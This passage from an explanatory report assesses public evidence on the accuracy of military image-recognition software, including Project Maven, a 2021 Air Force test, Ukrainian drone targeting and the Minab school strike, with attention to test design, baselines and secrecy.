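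The coverage a network needs depends on what happens to the inputs it refuses. A radar may send thousands of pulses, so a receiver that refuses 90% of the pulses it picks up can still identify the radar from the rest, provided the refusals are not concentrated on that radar. If a network reliably handled 20% of the roughly 10,000 alarms in the earlier search example, the analyst would still need about 22 of the original 28 hours to check the rest. A ship under missile attack has no time for a second look, so a refusal may be as harmful as a wrong answer.

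Refusal also makes testing slower. If a network answers only 10% of inputs, testers would need about 3,000 independent inputs to get the 299 error-free answers that support an error limit of 1%. They would need that many for every combination of terrain, range and sensor that the claim covers.

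## Results from military trials and combat

Armed forces have used image-recognition software in exercises and combat since 2017, but most public results are remarks by officials, reporters or manufacturers, with little description of the test. The best-known figures come from a US Air Force test and the Pentagon's Project Maven. Accounts of both describe the software as AI or computer vision without naming the type of network, but both probably used CNNs, the usual tool for finding objects in images at the time. The results can't show whether another kind of network would have done better.

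### The Air Force test described in 2021

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (listed in Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021), the program performed well at first, with data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson estimated that the program was right about 25% of the time, although its confidence was 90%.

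The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so this account doesn't show how much each contributed. The angle alone could have caused a large drop in accuracy, as it did in the ATRNet-STAR radar tests. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. That is plausible, but confirming it would require retraining the program on overhead images from the second sensor, and Defense One reports no such test.

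The article also leaves out the kind of sensor, the number of images and the number of possible answers. If the program got five of 20 images right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would be 9% to 49%. If it got 250 of 1,000 right, the interval would be 22% to 28%. An accuracy of 25% would be worse than guessing between two equally common answers, but ten times as accurate as guessing among 40.

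Simpson did not conclude that the Air Force should abandon automatic recognition. Defense One explains that a military may have many images of one kind, such as overhead views, but few of other kinds because they had no use on the battlefield. A program trained on those images is likely to have gaps where the next war requires a different view.

### Project Maven from Somalia to the Pacific

Project Maven began in April 2017 as an effort to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video, and later added satellite images. Its detections now go into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines them with other intelligence and helps commanders choose targets and assign weapons. The platform's usefulness therefore depends on much more than the accuracy of its image recognition.

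Many of the public details come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Project Maven in 2026. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first algorithms, used in Somalia, examined each video frame separately, so their labels flickered on and off. At 30 frames a second, if a detector recognised a truck in a random 60% of frames, its label would appear or disappear about 14 times a second. A real detector would flicker less because neighbouring frames are similar, but the analysts found the flickering distracting and soon stopped using the software. They tried it again after a specialist in drone video came to help them adjust it.

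In the book review *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. During a live raid, however, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

Later results come from Manson's interviews with The Wire China and with Bateman, published in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Bloomberg published a comparison with soldiers in 2024, which York (2024) summarised in *NYT* for the Kyiv Independent.

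| Place or date | Task | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, date not given | Recognising objects against a mostly green background | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Recognising tanks and other objects, including in snow | 10–30% before retraining | The Wire China |
| Published in 2024 | Identifying a tank in various kinds of imagery | About 60%, or 30% in snow; soldiers 84% | York |
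| Demonstration in summer 2025 | Recognising a Chinese destroyer | Correct "sometimes" | Bateman and Manson |

These results involve different objects and places, and probably different measures, so they do not show a trend. The 60% might be the share of tanks that the software found, or the share that it named correctly after finding them. Neither York's article nor the interviews give the number of images or the rate of false alarms.

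The fall to 30% in snow is also hard to interpret without a figure for soldiers in snow. If their accuracy fell as far, the snow probably hid much of what identifies a tank. If their accuracy stayed near 84%, the images still contained enough information to identify one, and the software failed to use it.

Later events in Ukraine suggest that training was a large part of the problem. Manson told The Wire China that the United States redirected satellites, collected images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms. Detection scores then began to recover, though the additional satellite images themselves may have helped, as may the snow melting by spring. Manson gives no score for the retrained algorithms. The retraining also took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war.

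Work on ships has had mixed results. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, but Manson reports that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. On a boat with one camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. More training images would not show what is behind the drop, but a second camera might. Manson also told Bateman that automatic target recognition on new US drones had not been successful. Some of the reasons, such as late software, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the system to many kinds of drone, had little to do with accuracy.

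### Newer official statements

The 2024 figures are out of date, since developers have had more than two years to retrain the software. Neither the Pentagon nor the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, appears to have published newer ones. NGA claims "high accuracy" for Maven in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, gave a figure for speed instead, saying the delay in processing images had improved by 80% in a year.

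Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the platform had that many users by September 2026. Such wide use suggests the system is useful, but personnel may value its maps and shared data more than its detections. Orders can also increase the number of users. According to Air Force Times, a March 2026 Pentagon memo pushed all the services to adopt Maven by September.

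### Analysts working with software

Software that is less accurate than human analysts can still find more targets if it searches a larger area. Suppose 1,000 tanks are spread evenly over an area, and analysts have time to search a tenth of it. At 84% accuracy, they would find 84 tanks. Software that searched the whole area would find 600 at 60% accuracy, or 300 at 30%. Maven's developers made a similar argument when they objected to direct comparisons between algorithms and people.

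The advantage depends on the false-alarm rate. Whitworth estimated that an object of interest fills about 0.02% of a satellite camera's view, or one patch in 5,000, so at a rate of 1%, analysts would have to dismiss about 50 empty patches for every target.

The most favourable public comparison comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq War cell with more than 2,000 staff (Probasco, 2024). Maven highlights satellite and other images for analysts to review. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco interviewed members of the corps and watched one of its Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which soldiers find targets and, in the final stages, fire live rounds at practice targets.

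Recognition may account for only a small part of this hundredfold difference in staff. The software also gave soldiers direct access to satellite data, passed requests up the chain of command and helped match targets to weapons. An exercise also differs from a war in many ways. The comparison is good evidence that the whole system saved labour, but it says little about how often its detections were right.

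Soldiers in the same programme noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and its developers quickly improved it through training. This is encouraging, but such declines are easier to notice and correct in an exercise, because someone knows where the practice targets are.

Other favourable reports also focus on time. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in October 2021 that, in a simulated battle, AI had cut the time to identify a target and decide how to respond from as much as five hours to one hour, and had improved accuracy. Whitworth said in May 2025 that, in an exercise, one unit using Maven had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025).

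During the war in Ukraine, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help find possible Russian targets and passed their locations to the Ukrainians. Kraus reports that the corps shared 70 locations on some days, with a record of 267. Analysts evidently found the detections worth using, but these counts don't show how many were correct. One officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The detections may have been nearly all correct, or the officer may have stopped checking them carefully. A test could distinguish between these explanations by adding known false detections and counting how many the officer rejects.

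In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, calls computer vision mature and argues that the main barriers to using it are institutional. Pierson also distinguishes between telling a tank from a truck, which is often enough for intelligence analysis, and telling a T-72 from a T-90, which targeting may require. A system can be mature enough for the easier task without being reliable at the harder one.

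Secrecy rules, one of Pierson's institutional barriers, can also directly reduce the accuracy of even a well-designed network. They routinely keep developers from seeing the images they need to retrain the network when an enemy changes its equipment or camouflage.

### Drones in Ukraine

In an interview published by Air Force Times in March 2026, Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that automatic targeting "allows us to capture less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He considered it effective in large offensives, where targets are in the open. A human operator makes the final decision to strike with the company's drones.

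Matviyuk's account is testimony from someone with front-line experience, but not a measured test. Matviyuk did not give the number of targets, their distance, the false-alarm rate or the share of targets that a human pilot would have found. "Capture" could mean recognising a target or locking on to one that a pilot has chosen. Camouflage may hide the features that identify a vehicle, or only make it look different from the training images. Showing the same video to experienced pilots would help to distinguish between these explanations.

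CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from a Washington think tank, is more favourable. It describes software that counters decoys and camouflage capable of deceiving the human eye, and reports that recognition range has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two in the best conditions. Both accounts can be right, because software may spot a hidden vehicle that a pilot would miss on a small video screen, yet still miss most other hidden vehicles.

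According to the same report, autonomous navigation raised the share of successful drone strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%, the most widely repeated figures from the war. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in March that Ukraine had retrained publicly available AI models on its own combat data and installed them on various drones. Many public models for recognising objects are CNNs, but not all of them are.

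These percentages measure hits, not correct identifications. The Decoder attributes the gain to guidance in the last part of the flight, where jamming often breaks the radio link to the pilot. Once a person has chosen a target, the software can follow it from frame to frame and steer towards it. That is much easier than deciding whether an unknown object is a tank, because the software has just seen the target from nearly the same angle and in the same light. According to The Decoder, none of the systems then in use handled the whole process from identification to strike.

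The size of the gain is also uncertain because estimates of the hit rate for manually controlled drones differ. The CSIS report, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military personnel and drone manufacturers, puts it at 10–20%. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites an unnamed Ukrainian official who put it at 30–50%. A rate of 70–80% would be at least 3.5 times the CSIS figure, but only 1.4 to 2.7 times the official's. Either increase would be valuable to an army that is short of drones and skilled pilots.

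Ukraine also uses image recognition on long-range drones. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) relays a Ukrainian ministry's account of how they work. Onboard cameras compare roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite images to work out the drone's position. Near the target, the software analyses live video to identify military equipment and adjust the strike. Success at navigation is weak evidence of success at recognising equipment, because vehicles, unlike roads, can move or be hidden under nets.

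The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported in June 2025 that both Russia and Ukraine had difficulty developing and using drones with machine learning.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported that at least 168 people died, including more than 100 children under 12. Members of Congress asked whether the military had used AI, including the Maven Smart System, to identify the school as a target.

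The reported cause was outdated information about the building. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from intelligence that did not show the school. The Los Angeles Times later also blamed ageing target databases, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

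Even a CNN that recognised the building perfectly in a satellite image might not have corrected that mistake. A school and a military office can look much the same from above, so the image may show little about how people use the building. The school's website would have been more informative. Software that compares old and new images might have flagged the wall, but someone would still have had to find out why it was there.

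The official explanation was still pending when Air Force Times published its account in March, so recognition software could still have contributed. The published evidence points instead to a failure to update and check target records, which may become more dangerous when other software speeds up target selection. Maven also uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets, but Manson told Bateman that the language models did not do the computer vision that found targets.

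The scale of the campaign is equally poor evidence that recognition works well. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which shows how quickly they could attack. But many of the targets may have come from existing lists, and the count includes any strikes that hit the wrong building.

### Secrecy and figures without a test design

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some results secret. An enemy could use a table of accuracy by terrain and weather to decide where to hide its tanks. Probasco considers the details of the Maven Smart System unsuitable for publication because the system is in operational use. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking favourable claims. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* concludes that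 many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

The public results are a selective sample. Officials have reason to publicise faster targeting, and manufacturers want to sell drones. Failures can also get disproportionate attention, because a drop to 25% is more newsworthy than a steady 80%. Simpson used the Air Force failure to argue for better training data. Matviyuk's admission is unusual for a manufacturer, but it also supports the company's decision to keep a human operator. Kraus suggests that Manson's sources may sometimes have offered a curated view of Maven.

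Articles also sometimes report the same result differently. York reports that Maven identifies tanks with 60% accuracy, falling to 30% in snow. Air Force Times gives 60% for objects in general and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Both articles cite Bloomberg. Air Force Times also describes the 2021 Air Force result as accuracy "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a change of sensor and angle and does not say the test took place in the field.

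The evidence comparing the software with people is also weak. A National Academies report on testing Air Force AI says users can be expected to judge a system against how well they performed without it. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's developers struggled to make this comparison because they had no human baseline. Bloomberg's 84% figure for soldiers is only a partial baseline, since a fair comparison would require testing soldiers and software on the same images with a comparable time limit.

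The labels used to train and test the software may have been unreliable too. Maven first relied on volunteers from the armed services, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial firms then took over, with varying success, and NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. If the test labels came from the same process, errors in them would have distorted the accuracy figures.

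NGA has since created a more formal process for evaluating models. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has set criteria, designed a standard form for describing models and accredited two models, one of them from Maven. The agency could publish the number of test images, how it chose them and the human baseline without revealing the conditions in which a model performs worst.
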